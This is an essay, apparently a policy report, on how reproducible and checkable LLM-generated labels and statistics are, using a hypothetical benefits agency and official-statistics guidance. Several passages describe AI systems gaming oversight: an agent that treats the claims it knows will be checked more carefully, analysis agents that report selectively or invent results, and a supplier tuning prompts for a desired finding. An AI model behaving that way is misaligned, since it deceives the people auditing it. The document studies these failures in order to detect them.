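An LLM that reads the same claim file twice may label the decision "right" one time and "wrong" the other, whereas code that divides 1,000 by 100,000 gives the same answer every time. This variation is partly deliberate, because an LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each one at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. Setting its "temperature" to zero makes it always pick the most probable token, which should remove the variation.

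Even when an LLM always picks the most probable token, it often gives different outputs for the same input, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. Computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer keeps only three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two fours first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up its sums. The LLM can therefore compute slightly different probabilities for the same claim file when the server is busy. If two tokens were nearly tied, it may pick the other one, which can change everything it writes afterward.

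Thinking Machines Lab and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) both attribute the variation between repeated runs to batching. Many people instead blame parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab reports that a graphics chip (GPU) gives identical results when it repeats the same multiplication a thousand times.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this numerical variation had little effect on tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1, but a considerable effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. So labels on the agency's borderline claims are the most likely to change.

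Suzuki (2026) reports the most detailed recent test in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*. He asked LLMs whether documents about blood glucose meters met particular requirements, and sent each of 70 requests, unchanged, five times a day on two days. He tested seven commercial models, each through two services. All fourteen combinations gave differing responses to at least one request, and twelve changed the label they gave for at least one. In one case, across five runs on the same day, Claude Opus 5.5 labelled a requirement "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. The "Satisfied" and "Not satisfied" responses cited different studies from the same document.

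Eight of the fourteen combinations did not accept a temperature of zero, so some of the variation was ordinary random sampling. Claude Haiku 4.5 did accept it, but still changed its label on four of the 70 requests through Anthropic's own service and on none through Amazon's. That difference could be chance, but the model's full response varied on 31 requests through one service and two through the other, a difference very unlikely to be chance. An agency that records only the model's name may therefore be unable to repeat its own test.

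A total can be much more stable than the labels behind it. Suppose 2,000 of the agency's decisions are borderline, and the reporting system has a 50% chance of labelling each one "wrong", independently in each run. It labels all other decisions "right". The reported error rate would then usually fall between 0.96% and 1.04%, but about 1,000 decisions would change labels between any two runs, and only about half of those on one run's error list would be on the next. The rate is reproducible enough for the minister, but the list isn't reproducible enough for a claimant whose review depends on being on it.

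In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, 11 of 200 labels changed between runs at temperature zero. The researchers calculated that unstable labels could move their main result, a rate of 26.1%, by at most about 1.4 percentage points. The effect was this small partly because the LLM overruled their conventional software in only 12.7% of cases, whereas at the agency the LLM decides every label.

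### Partial remedies for the variation

An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can remove most of this variation by making the server add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Suzuki tested this setting with the model Gemma 4 31B and eight simultaneous senders. Five of 70 labels varied between runs with the setting off, while all 350 responses were identical with it on, though the run took 18% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for SGLang, another open-source program for running LLMs.

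Suzuki also built a pipeline that stored a hash at every stage, from reading the documents to writing the assessment. On the same type of GPU, every hash matched across repeated runs of 776 assessments. On a different type, 34 labels changed, and the hashes showed at which stage each difference began. Suzuki's company built this pipeline, and nobody outside it has yet reproduced the result.

An agency that uses a hosted model has fewer options. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that fixing the "seed", the number that determines an LLM's random choices, usually can't remove variation from the provider's servers. A rerun may also use different information. If the reporting system looks up incomes in a live tax database, a rerun in June may find corrected figures that did not exist in March. The agency can avoid this by saving what the LLM received from each lookup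 and replaying it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) suggests combining several answers to the same request, which reduces random variation but not errors the LLM makes every time.

### Models that change or disappear

Even a carefully recorded prompt is of limited use once the model has been retired. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of LLMs in the abstracts of biomedical papers. In 42% of them, the model had already been retired by publication or was due to be retired within two years. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, and a third of the papers that used it came out after its retirement.

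*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ranked eight models, and only a month later the provider withdrew four of them. One was Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model that people can still run elsewhere, though Suzuki's results suggest they might not get the same answers.

A model's retirement can also distort a statistic without anyone noticing. *When the Model Retires* (2026) found that in some applications the software caught the resulting error and passed it on as if the LLM had written it. Suppose this happened to 30,000 of the agency's claims in April, and the code counted only labels that read "wrong". The number of "wrong" labels might fall from 1,000 to 700, and the report would show an improvement to 0.7%.

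Wolfrath and colleagues recommend reporting the exact version of a model and, where long-term reproducibility matters, archiving an open-weight one. They warn that providers may alter a hosted model without changing its name. The agency could detect such changes by sending the model the same few hundred test claims every month and looking for unusual shifts in the labels. Before a model's planned retirement, the agency could run it and its replacement on the same claims for a month. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a fall in the error rate came from better decisions or a different reporting model.

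According to Suzuki, manufacturers of medical devices must keep their technical documents for at least ten years. Companies usually offer a hosted model for a far shorter time. Once the model is withdrawn, only the stored outputs remain, so a reader can see what the LLM wrote at the time but can't check whether it would write the same again.

### Reasons that may not be the real ones

The agency might also store the reason the LLM gives for each label. But like an LLM's claim to have considered alternatives, this reason may not describe what led to the label.

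In Suzuki's results, the passages that the LLM cited often changed even when its label stayed the same in all five runs. With some models, this happened on as many as 30 of the 70 requests. The reason on file may therefore be only one of several that the LLM would have given. The changes don't prove that the reasons were false, since two passages can support the same conclusion.

Lineage can show which documents an LLM received, but not which of them affected its answer. The agency could test for this by running the claim again without the passage the LLM cited, just as it could test an assessment by removing the call summaries. Software can also check that each quotation appears in the file. In Suzuki's pipeline, a rule of this kind set 32 of 776 labels to "Cannot determine". This check catches invented quotations but not irrelevant ones, and KPMG's sources were often irrelevant.

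### What a complete trail leaves unchecked

A record can be false even when every step in tracing a statistic back to it checks out. If the cleaner's employer had printed the wrong pay on her payslip, every hash would still match. A reproducible pipeline can also repeat an error, so the reporting system could wrongly label her refusal "right" a hundred times in a row. Variation between runs is a sign that a case is uncertain, and an agency that removes it loses that sign unless it deliberately tries other settings.

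Keeping raw records also creates a privacy risk. The agency would hold payslips, call recordings and perhaps medical letters for millions of claims, and thieves or curious employees could misuse them. The storage is affordable. If each claim file takes up 10 megabytes, a month's claims need one terabyte and ten years' claims need 120. To reduce the privacy risk, the agency can restrict access to the originals and publish only totals and hashes. It can also delete files after a fixed period, but then nobody can use them to check a label.

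Above all, someone has to check the trail. Anyone could have checked KPMG's footnotes, but the errors stayed public for months. The agency's records would be even easier to neglect, because outsiders couldn't read them. Its managers would have to pay caseworkers to decide some of the claims behind the 1% again from the original payslips.

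## What checking a sample can and cannot certify

Suppose caseworkers pick 300 of March's claims at random, decide them again from the original payslips and find no errors. If the system got 1% of all claims wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So the agency can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. This is the rule of three: if a random sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the 95% upper limit for the error rate is about 3/*n*.

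Drug researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule has appeared in the medical literature since 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no events doesn't show that a drug is harmless, and advises readers to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they checked for side effects.

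The rule works much less well for rare errors. Suppose that ten of the 100,000 decisions are grave errors, such as cutting off a family's only income. A check of 300 claims has about a 3% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, caseworkers would have to check about 26,000 claims, which would keep more than 150 people busy for the month. On average, they would find only two or three of the ten.

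A spot-check can certify that errors are uncommon, but not that any particular unchecked claim is right or that the unchecked claims contain no serious errors.

### Correcting the AI's figure

A dozen caseworkers can redo about 2,000 claims a month at an hour each. The agency could use their results alone, but it can get a more precise figure by combining them with the reporting system's labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes how to do this. The method was intended for scientists who have cheap machine predictions for a huge number of cases and expensive measurements for a few.

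The method takes the AI's average over all cases and adds the average difference between the human and AI answers in a random sample. Suppose the reporting system labels 1% of all decisions wrong. In the 2,000 claims that caseworkers redo, it flags 20 errors, while the caseworkers find 60, including those 20. The corrected rate is

1% + (60 − 20)/2,000 = 3%

The 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √(*v*/*n* + *w*/*N*)

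where *n* is the 2,000 checked claims, *N* is all 100,000, *v* is the variance of the difference between the human and AI labels, and *w* is the variance of the AI labels. Here *v* is about 0.0196 and *w* about 0.0099, so the margin is about 0.6 percentage points. The human checks alone would also give 3%, but with a margin of 0.75 points. To get the margin down to 0.6 without the AI, caseworkers would have to check about 2,900 claims.

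The better the reporting system, the more it helps. If it caught 90% of the errors, the margin would shrink to less than 0.3 points. If it flagged 1% of claims at random, the corrected rate would still be about 3% on average, but the margin would be almost 0.9 points, which is worse than ignoring the AI. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this problem by adjusting how much weight the AI's labels get, down to none if they are useless. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human labels a study needs. It warns that researchers who treat AI labels as correct will plan for too few human labels.

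Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of an average is a version of the "difference estimator", which survey statisticians already used. Their main contribution is a way to apply the same idea to many other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients, using any machine-learning system.

The correction also lets the agency choose between settings A and B of the deciding system, where uneven detection had made the worse setting look better. If caseworkers redid 2,000 claims from each setting, the corrected rates would be close to the true 3% and 5%, and the margin for the difference would be about 0.8 points. The detection rates can differ because each setting has its own correction.

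Design-based supervised learning, a related method, corrects individual labels instead of the average. In a simple version, an unchecked claim keeps the AI's label, which is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. If every claim had a 2% chance of being checked, each checked claim stands for 50. Its new value is the AI's label plus 50 times the caseworker's label minus the AI's label, with the subtraction done first. The 40 errors that the AI missed among the checked claims add 2,000 to the 1,000 it flagged, and the rate is again 3%.

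If a caseworker happened to check the cleaner's claim, it would count as 50 errors. Analysts can use these corrected values to study, for example, whether people with irregular pay get more wrong decisions, although the figure of 50 is meaningless for her claim alone. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) tested the method on 18 labelling tasks from social science and found little bias and roughly accurate margins of error.

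None of these methods identifies the wrong decisions that nobody checked. A corrected rate of 3% means about 3,000 wrong decisions. The reporting system flagged 1,000 of them and the caseworkers found another 40, so nearly 2,000 people have a wrong decision that nobody has noticed.

### How often AI labels lead to wrong conclusions

Many researchers use AI labels without any such correction. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this leads to wrong conclusions. They had 18 LLMs produce 13 million labels for 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science datasets. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and again with each set of LLM labels, and counted the LLM result as wrong if the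 conclusions differed.

The error rate was 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. Random labels would have had an error rate of about 53%. Each figure is the average of two rates: how often the LLM labels showed a difference where the human labels showed none, and how often they missed or reversed a difference that the human labels did show. For GPT-4o, one of the best models, the first rate was 26% and the second was 36% (32% missed and 4% reversed).

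Accurate labels did not always prevent this. On one task, LLM labels with an F1 score of 0.96 still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time, because a comparison between groups depends on where the errors fall. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) explains that a regression on LLM labels is unbiased only if the labelling errors average out to zero in every group. Otherwise the comparison can show the opposite of the true difference, as it did for settings A and B. If the reporting system missed far more errors in claims from people with irregular pay than in other claims, managers could conclude that these people get better decisions than other claimants when they get worse ones.

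It was also easy to get a wrong result on purpose. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. A supplier that wanted to show its system treats two groups equally could try a few prompts and keep one that gave that result.

The 31% is probably not the chance that a typical study is wrong. Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong even when the human labels gave a result just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance and the LLM labels gave one just outside it. Mistakes were most common near that threshold. The human labels can also be wrong, although the researchers removed cases on which annotators disagreed. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old, and newer ones may do better. But the gains from size were already slowing.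 In the Llama family, the 70-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 32%, compared with 37% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

Baumann and colleagues also tested ways to reduce the errors. Using 100 human labels alone gave a false positive about 10% of the time, compared with 30% or more for a mix of human and LLM labels without a correction. Correction methods, including design-based supervised learning, reduced false positives but missed many more real differences. On average, 1,000 human labels alone gave an error rate of about 20%, lower than any method that used an LLM.

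This doesn't necessarily contradict *PPI++*, according to which the method's results are always at least as precise as those from human labels alone. Baumann and colleagues tested different corrections, and they counted yes-or-no conclusions instead of measuring the width of the margins of error. For the agency, both results suggest giving priority to the caseworkers' random sample, which provides most of the information. The AI's labels can make the estimate somewhat more precise.

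### Conditions for a valid spot-check

These calculations depend on how the agency chooses the claims and who checks them. The most basic requirement is a random sample. If caseworkers redo only the 1,000 decisions that the reporting system flagged, they will learn how many were false alarms but nothing about the 2,000 errors it missed. If they rely on appeals, they will miss everyone who accepted a wrong refusal. Even random samples can mislead if the agency draws several and publishes only the best. If the true error rate is 1%, five samples of 300 have about a 22% chance of including at least one with no errors.

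Missing files cause a similar problem. If caseworkers can't find 30 of the 300 files and the other 270 contain no errors, the error rate in the sample could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, and the files may be missing for a reason that also makes errors likely.

Claims can have different chances of being checked, but the agency must know each claim's chance, and none can be zero. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) discusses the common practice of having an expert review cases where two human checkers disagree. It recommends also giving the expert some cases where the checkers agree, because otherwise nobody can discover what both get wrong. This matters even more with two AI checkers. If caseworkers looked only at claims where the two disagreed, they would never see the double payslips that both had missed.

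The unchecked cases also have to resemble the checked ones. A sample from March supports a conclusion about March, but not about April if the supplier updates the deciding system on 1 April. It also supports no conclusion about housing claims, because none could have been in the sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to some kinds of change between the checked and unchecked cases, but the agency would have to know what kind of change had occurred. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), which tested six LLMs on a data analysis task, describes its results as a snapshot because the models' behaviour changes with updates.

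The agency can deal with this by checking continuously. If the dozen caseworkers redo about 100 claims every working day and the true error rate is 1%, they will find about five errors a week. If an update raises the rate to 4%, they will find about twenty. They would have noticed the change in April that did not show up in the monthly report, probably within a week.

Clustered errors make a sample less reliable if the agency draws claims in groups rather than one by one. Suppose the deciding system processes the month's claims in 25 batches of 4,000, and a fault affects one batch. A random sample of 300 individual claims will include about twelve from that batch. Checking three whole batches would take 40 times as much work but have only a 12% chance of including the faulty one. Drawing claims from only a few offices to save effort can also weaken the check, because the formula for correlated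 checkers applies to claims drawn in groups too. If caseworkers take 100 claims from each of three regional offices, and errors in the same office have a correlation of 0.05, the 300 claims provide only about as much information as 50 independent ones. Finding no errors would then put the error rate below about 6%, rather than 1%.

Caseworkers also have to recognise errors. If they notice only half of the errors in the claims they redo, a clean sample of 300 puts the error rate below about 2%. Their mistakes cause more trouble when the agency uses their answers to correct the AI's.

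Chew and Williams simulated 50,000 cases, an AI system that labelled all of them, and two fallible human checkers who labelled a tenth. They corrected the AI's labels using the checkers' combined verdict, then calculated intervals meant to contain the true overall rate 95% of the time. The intervals contained it only 82% of the time in the easiest version of the simulation and 43% in the hardest. Combining two opinions didn't solve the problem because both checkers tended to get the same difficult cases wrong.

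The proposed solution is to have an expert judge a random part of the human sample. This brought the intervals' coverage back to about 95%, although in the hardest version they were almost five times as wide.

At the agency, a senior caseworker might phone the employers for 500 of the 2,000 checked claims. If the calls revealed five errors that the first caseworker had missed because the payslips were misleading, that would be 1% of the 500, so the estimated error rate would rise from 3% to 4%, and the margin would grow from 0.6 points to about 1.1. The new estimate would be less precise but closer to the truth. It still couldn't correct for errors that both caseworkers made.

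For some labels, there may be no reliable answer to compare with. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026) proposes a way to test LLM labels in such cases. The test could help an agency decide whether the labels are usable at all, but the agency would still need trusted answers from people to calculate the correction described above.

Finally, the AI systems must not treat the checked cases differently from the rest. Suppose the caseworkers put a note in each file they are about to redo, and the reporting system reads it. Even without any intent on the system's part, the added text might lead it to examine the file more carefully. Suppose it then flags 55 of the 60 errors in the 2,000 checked claims but only a third of the errors elsewhere. The corrected rate would be about 1.3%, when the true rate is 3%.

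The agency can detect this by comparing how often the reporting system flags errors inside and outside the sample. In this example, it flags 2.75% of the checked claims and 1% of the others, a gap far too large to be chance. The human checks alone would still show 3%. But if the deciding system could tell which claims caseworkers would redo, and decided only those carefully, the human checks would be misleading too. The comparison might not reveal this, because a lower rate of flagged errors in the sample could also mean that the reporting system had labelled the sampled claims differently.

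Training on the checked cases has a similar effect. If the supplier uses the 2,000 claims to improve the reporting system, the system may learn the right answers for those claims without improving much on others. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data for training and for the correction makes the errors look too small and the margins too narrow. The agency should withhold some checked claims from the supplier, or divide all the checked claims into five parts and calculate the correction for each part using a model trained on the other four.

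### Choosing claims after the fact and by harm

The simplest way to keep the systems from recognising checked claims is to choose the claims after both systems have finished. At the end of March, the agency stores every file, decision and label in a form that nobody can change unnoticed. It then draws the sample using a number that nobody could know in advance, such as the result of a public lottery in April. Neither the systems nor their suppliers can prepare for the check, because the sample doesn't exist on the day of the decision.

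An agency can also check decisions from earlier months. If a tribunal finds the double-payslip fault in June, caseworkers can draw a new sample from March, provided the agency kept the files. But the check comes too late to prevent harm, and some evidence disappears. An employer may have closed by June, or a claimant may no longer remember what she told the agency. The original decision may also have caused debts that a correction can't undo.

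A random sample of all claims can still miss rare, grave errors. To reduce this risk, the agency can stratify the sample by dividing the claims into groups and checking a larger share of some groups than others. Suppose it can identify 2,000 claims where a wrong refusal could leave someone without food or a home, and all ten grave errors are among them. Checking about 520 of these claims gives a 95% chance of finding at least one grave error. Sampling from all 100,000 claims would take 26,000 checks to give the same chance.

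The caseworkers could spend the rest of their month on 1,480 of the other 98,000 claims. They would then have to weight the results:

| | All claims | Checked | Wrong in the sample | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal could be disastrous | 2,000 | 520 | 52 | 10% |
| Other claims | 98,000 | 1,480 | 44 | 3.0% |
| Total, weighted by number of claims | 100,000 | 2,000 | 96 | 3.1% |

Dividing 96 by 2,000 would give 4.8%, which is too high because the sample deliberately includes more of the claims where errors are common.

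A general sample can reveal little about a small group. If 5% of claimants have irregular pay, a random sample of 300 claims will contain about 15 of theirs, and finding no errors in 15 claims is compatible with an error rate of 18%. An agency that wants to know whether it treats these claimants properly has to sample enough of their claims separately.

The agency has to sort the claims before it knows which decisions are wrong. If the deciding system failed to record that a claimant has a disabled child, her claim may go into the large group, where it has only a 1.5% chance of being checked. The agency should therefore sort claims using the original files where it can, and always check some claims in the large group.

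An LLM could help by predicting which labels are likely to be wrong, so that caseworkers find more errors per hour. One method that Baumann and colleagues tested chooses most cases this way and the rest uniformly at random. They found that the selection method made little difference to their results. It might matter more at an agency where serious errors are concentrated in a few types of claim.

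### Labels and overall judgements

Caseworkers can check a sample of the reporting system's labels because there are 100,000 of them and each has an answer that a person can look up. A monthly report also contains judgements such as "the deciding system is ready for housing claims." Caseworkers can't sample a single judgement like this, and it could be wrong even if every label were correct, because it depends on many choices about which figures to use and how much they matter.

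Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, show how much such choices can matter. In nearly 5,000 runs, they gave an LLM agent one of three datasets, a hypothesis and a precise definition of what to estimate. One dataset came from METR's trial of AI programming tools, and agents used it to decide whether the tools slowed developers down. Each agent chose how to clean the data, which variables to include and which statistical model to use.

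A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses, some of them for invented results. The remaining analyses still disagreed, and in one dataset some found a positive effect and others a negative one. Agents that the researchers had encouraged to search for supporting results endorsed the hypothesis more often than agents told that it was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. Only describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made much less difference.

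The auditor's approval is weaker evidence because the auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models that did the analyses. The auditor rejected 18% of that model's work and 26% to 48% of the others'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have done better work, or the auditor may have overlooked mistakes that it would have made itself.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) examined how agents assigned opposing views arrive at different results. In each of ten rounds, an agent tried ten analyses of the data and used the results to decide what to try next. Agents with opposing views got nearly identical results in the first round, but they then moved towards different kinds of analysis and finally chose to report results that suited their views. Someone who checked only the analysis in the final report might find no mistake in it. They would need to see the other 99 analyses to detect the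 selection.

The agency can run the whole assessment many times, using different models and neutral, sceptical and favourable instructions, to see how much the conclusion varies. Bertran and colleagues recommend reporting the full range of results together with the prompts. If 60 of 100 assessments conclude that the deciding system is ready for housing claims and 40 conclude that it isn't, the managers will know that the answer depends on choices that the original report didn't mention. If all 100 agree, they may still all be wrong, since they could all have used the same faulty income figures. The agency would have sampled what LLMs might write, without sampling any cases with known answers.

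Managers could also wait to see whether the judgements turn out to be right, but there is only one a month. By the rule of three, even 36 correct judgements in a row would only put the failure rate below about 8%. Collecting that many would take three years, and the supplier would probably have replaced the reporting model by then.

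## What statistical offices require of generative AI

The head of the benefits agency can cancel the monthly sample to save money, change how the report counts errors, or show the report only to the minister. A national statistical office has less freedom, because voters use its figures to judge the government that funds it. A government with rising unemployment might gain if the office narrowed its definition of "unemployed" just before an election.

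The United Nations Statistics Division's *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* sets out ten rules that help to prevent this. Offices must choose their methods for strictly professional reasons, publish results impartially and explain their sources and procedures. They must keep data about individual people and firms confidential and use them only for statistics. They have the right to comment when someone misinterprets or misuses their figures. European statisticians adopted the principles in 1991, and the UN General Assembly endorsed them in 2014. The Assembly's resolution isn't binding like a treaty, so the principles have force mainly where national laws and codes repeat them.

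Although the principles are older than LLMs, several apply to them directly. An office that uses an LLM to classify survey answers has to disclose this, because the LLM is part of its procedure. Its staff can't paste people's answers into a public chatbot if the provider may use them for its own purposes. If a provider changes a hosted model without notice, it has changed the office's method for commercial reasons, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that methods should be chosen for professional reasons. But the principles don't specify how accurate a statistic has to be.

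### How much offices use it

In 2024 UNECE surveyed 37 national and four international organisations that work on official statistics. Choi and colleagues report that 71% were using or trying generative AI for programming, 46% for data processing (such as classifying survey answers) and 39% for analysis (which includes writing reports). Most had no policy on generative AI yet. An organisation counted as a user whether it had run one small trial or relied on an LLM every month, so the survey doesn't show how many published figures AI has affected.

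AI use in British official statistics still seems to be mostly experimental or administrative, though the Office for Statistics Regulation reported in 2026 that there was "no single overall view" of it. Statistics Netherlands began studying LLMs in September 2023 because it didn't know enough to judge whether they were suitable (*Large language models at CBS*, 2025). AIML4OS, a European project on AI in official statistics, built several LLM prototypes without formally evaluating them and warns that they are not ready for routine use.

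*Federal Statistics Enters the Age of AI* (Gerard, 2026) reports that the US Census Bureau uses LLMs to turn people's descriptions of their work into industry and occupation codes. In 2012, software coded about 30% of cases and clerks coded the rest. With LLMs, the bureau sends clerks about 500,000 fewer cases a year. Errors in these codes are more likely to change a published statistic than errors in a meeting summary.

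### What the guidance obliges an office to do

In December 2023, a UNECE group published a white paper on LLMs that mostly explored possible uses. Kipkeeva's *Generative AI for Official Statistics* lists the white paper's topics as classification and coding, validation, data generation, and drafting. UNECE's generative-AI project then collected case studies, using a template in which each office describes how it tested its system, what could go wrong and how it reduces the risks. UNECE also has a framework for responsible AI, which The Living Library describes as practical guidance on principles such as fairness, accountability, transparency and validity. All of this is advice that an office can ignore without penalty.

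The UK's Code of Practice for Statistics has more force, because the regulator assesses statistics against it when deciding whether to accredit them. Under version 3.0, published in October 2025, producers must treat AI like any other statistical method. New statistics must follow the Code from the start, and producers of existing ones need a dated plan for closing any gaps. The regulator's guidance on statistical models is supposed to provide the details for AI, but the regulator was still revising that guidance when it published its 2026 report. The regulator also asked the National Statistician's Office to explain how existing rules apply to AI. Lester's *Supporting the adoption of AI in government statistics* describes a cross-government group that is reviewing the guidance and gathering case studies.

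Elsewhere, common rules were still under discussion in 2026. The heads of Europe's statistical offices met in Luxembourg in February, and Statistics Poland's *AI in official statistics* reports a growing need for a common approach. At the American event that Gerard describes, speakers recommended documentation, validation, monitoring and human review but did not set rules.

Australia's national office has a policy of its own. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *AI transparency statement* (2026) follows a government-wide policy on AI. The table compares it with the UN principles and with what the UK regulator plans to cover:

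| Duty | UN principles | UK regulator's planned guidance | Australia's statistical office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Explain sources, methods and procedures | Transparency | Publish a statement of AI uses and update it every year |
| Human review | No specific duty | Human oversight | Staff would review the output of possible new uses, such as testing |
| Validation | Choose methods on scientific grounds | Quality assurance | Measure performance, investigate reported faults, review systems periodically |
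| Traceability | No specific duty | Not listed separately | Use forms of AI that are "transparent and traceable" |
| Accountability | Publish the laws that govern the statistical system | Clear accountability for outputs | Appoint an accountable official and a Chief AI Officer |

An outsider can easily check some of these duties, such as whether the Australian office has published its statement this year. Human review is harder to check, because "oversight" covers both a reviewer who approves 500 labels an hour and one who reads every file. Traceability is harder still. The Australian statement includes generative AI among the office's tools, and for generative AI "traceable" can probably mean only that the office keeps every prompt and answer, not that it can show how a prompt led to an answer.

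If the benefits agency published its 1% error rate as an official statistic in Britain, it would have to explain that an LLM had produced the labels. The regulator might then object that the LLM missed too many errors, but the agency couldn't look up in advance how many missed errors the regulator would accept.

### Australia's occupation descriptions

The Australian bureau used an LLM to help rewrite the country's official list of occupations, which determines how statisticians count jobs. According to ANZSCO Search, a private website about skilled migration, the old list described tasks for groups of occupations, while the new one describes them for each occupation. The bureau therefore needed more than a thousand lists of tasks.

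Andrew Leigh, the minister who oversaw the bureau, described the work in The Canberra Times' *Government getting high-quality results from AI* (2024). The bureau's data scientists gave ChatGPT a prompt of more than 480 words based on the existing public list, so no confidential data were involved. They measured the quality of the answers and revised the prompt repeatedly until precision and recall both reached about 69%. Precision is the share of ChatGPT's tasks that match the experts' list, and recall is the share of the experts' tasks that ChatGPT includes. If the experts and ChatGPT each list ten tasks for an occupation, about seven will match, and ChatGPT will have missed about three of the experts' tasks and added about three others.

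Some of the additions may be correct, because jobs have changed since the first edition in 2006. A reviewer can cross out a wrong task on the page but has to know the job to notice a missing one, as with omissions in AI-written summaries.

The bureau also asked experts to tell ChatGPT's descriptions from those written by people. Leigh writes that two-thirds "got it wrong", while Information Age's *ABS used ChatGPT to write ANZSCO job descriptions* reports that two-thirds couldn't tell the difference. Leigh presents the result as a sign of quality. It also means that reviewers couldn't rely on clumsy writing to identify descriptions that needed a closer look, and the 69% precision suggests that many of them needed one.

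Bureau analysts then reviewed and built on the drafts. Leigh estimates that ChatGPT saved about 1,600 hours, or roughly an hour and a half per occupation, but he doesn't say how many tasks the analysts changed. That number would have been more useful to another office than the hours saved. Correcting 30% of the tasks would mean the final versions relied heavily on the analysts' review, while correcting 2% would mean either that most of ChatGPT's additions were right or that the analysts accepted too many of them.

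The bureau published a draft for comment, disclosed its use of generative AI and explained how people had reviewed the output. It held four rounds of consultation in 2023 and 2024 (Australian Treasury, 2024). Choi and colleagues note that no stakeholder raised concerns about the AI, and conclude that openness and careful review had earned public support. The lack of objections is weak evidence of support, since many respondents probably cared only about how the list described their own occupation. After the list came out, *OSCA's quiet arrival* (2025), an opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations, raised the use of ChatGPT, along with a concern that merging occupations could hide important distinctions.

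Consultation was still a good safeguard because it was fairly independent of ChatGPT. A magistrate knows what is missing from a description of a magistrate's work, and doesn't share the model's gaps in knowledge. But nobody has to respond. For the next update, the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Consultation draft* (2026) reports 323 submissions, from governments, businesses, unions and individuals among others. ANZSCO Search counts 1,156 occupations in the current list. Unless many submissions covered several occupations, most occupations got no comment, and those without a union or trade association were probably the most likely to be missed.

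The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *OSCA* (2024) records that in July 2025, nearly eight months after publication, the bureau corrected "minor errors" in the tasks of five occupations, including magistrate and steel fixer. It doesn't give the cause, so people rather than AI may have made these mistakes. Five occupations out of 1,156 is few, but the count includes only errors that somebody noticed.

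The benefits agency couldn't copy most of this. The occupation list is public and changes every few years, and thousands of people know each large occupation well. The agency's 100,000 monthly labels are confidential, and usually only one claimant knows the facts behind each.

### Why nobody sets an error limit

Simply requiring LLMs to be, say, 95% accurate wouldn't work well as guidance, because the accuracy of published totals also depends on whether the mistakes cancel out. Suppose 100,000 survey responses include 2,000 from nurses and 5,000 from care assistants. One LLM codes 99% of the responses correctly, but all 1,000 of its mistakes are care assistants coded as nurses, so the published number of nurses rises by half, to 3,000. Another LLM makes 5,000 mistakes, but each occupation loses about as many people as it gains, so the published totals are nearly right.

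Lynda Laughlin, who heads the Census Bureau's industry and occupation statistics branch, said at the American event that agencies need to know where errors concentrate, how they affect published statistics and when people still have to review cases. Answering these questions would reveal the first LLM's fault, which its overall accuracy does not show. The questions are also a good reason not to set the same limit for every use.

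An office could still set an error limit for each statistic before testing the LLM. For example, it could decide that AI coding must not change the number of nurses by more than 2%, compared with experts' coding of a random sample. The first LLM would fail and the second would probably pass. Choosing the limit beforehand matters because an office that has already paid for a system will be tempted to accept whatever error it finds. David Matteson, director of the US National Institute of Statistical Sciences, similarly said at the event that statisticians should help design these systems from the beginning, rather than be asked to approve them after deployment.

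Applying any limit also requires a trustworthy answer to compare the tool's output with. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Methodological News, June Quarter 2026* (2026) describes a framework for testing tools such as chatbots. A human expert designs scenarios, and an LLM uses them to generate questions with "ground-truth" answers. The tool under test answers the questions, and a separate LLM scores its responses against the ground-truth answers, using measures that an expert chose.

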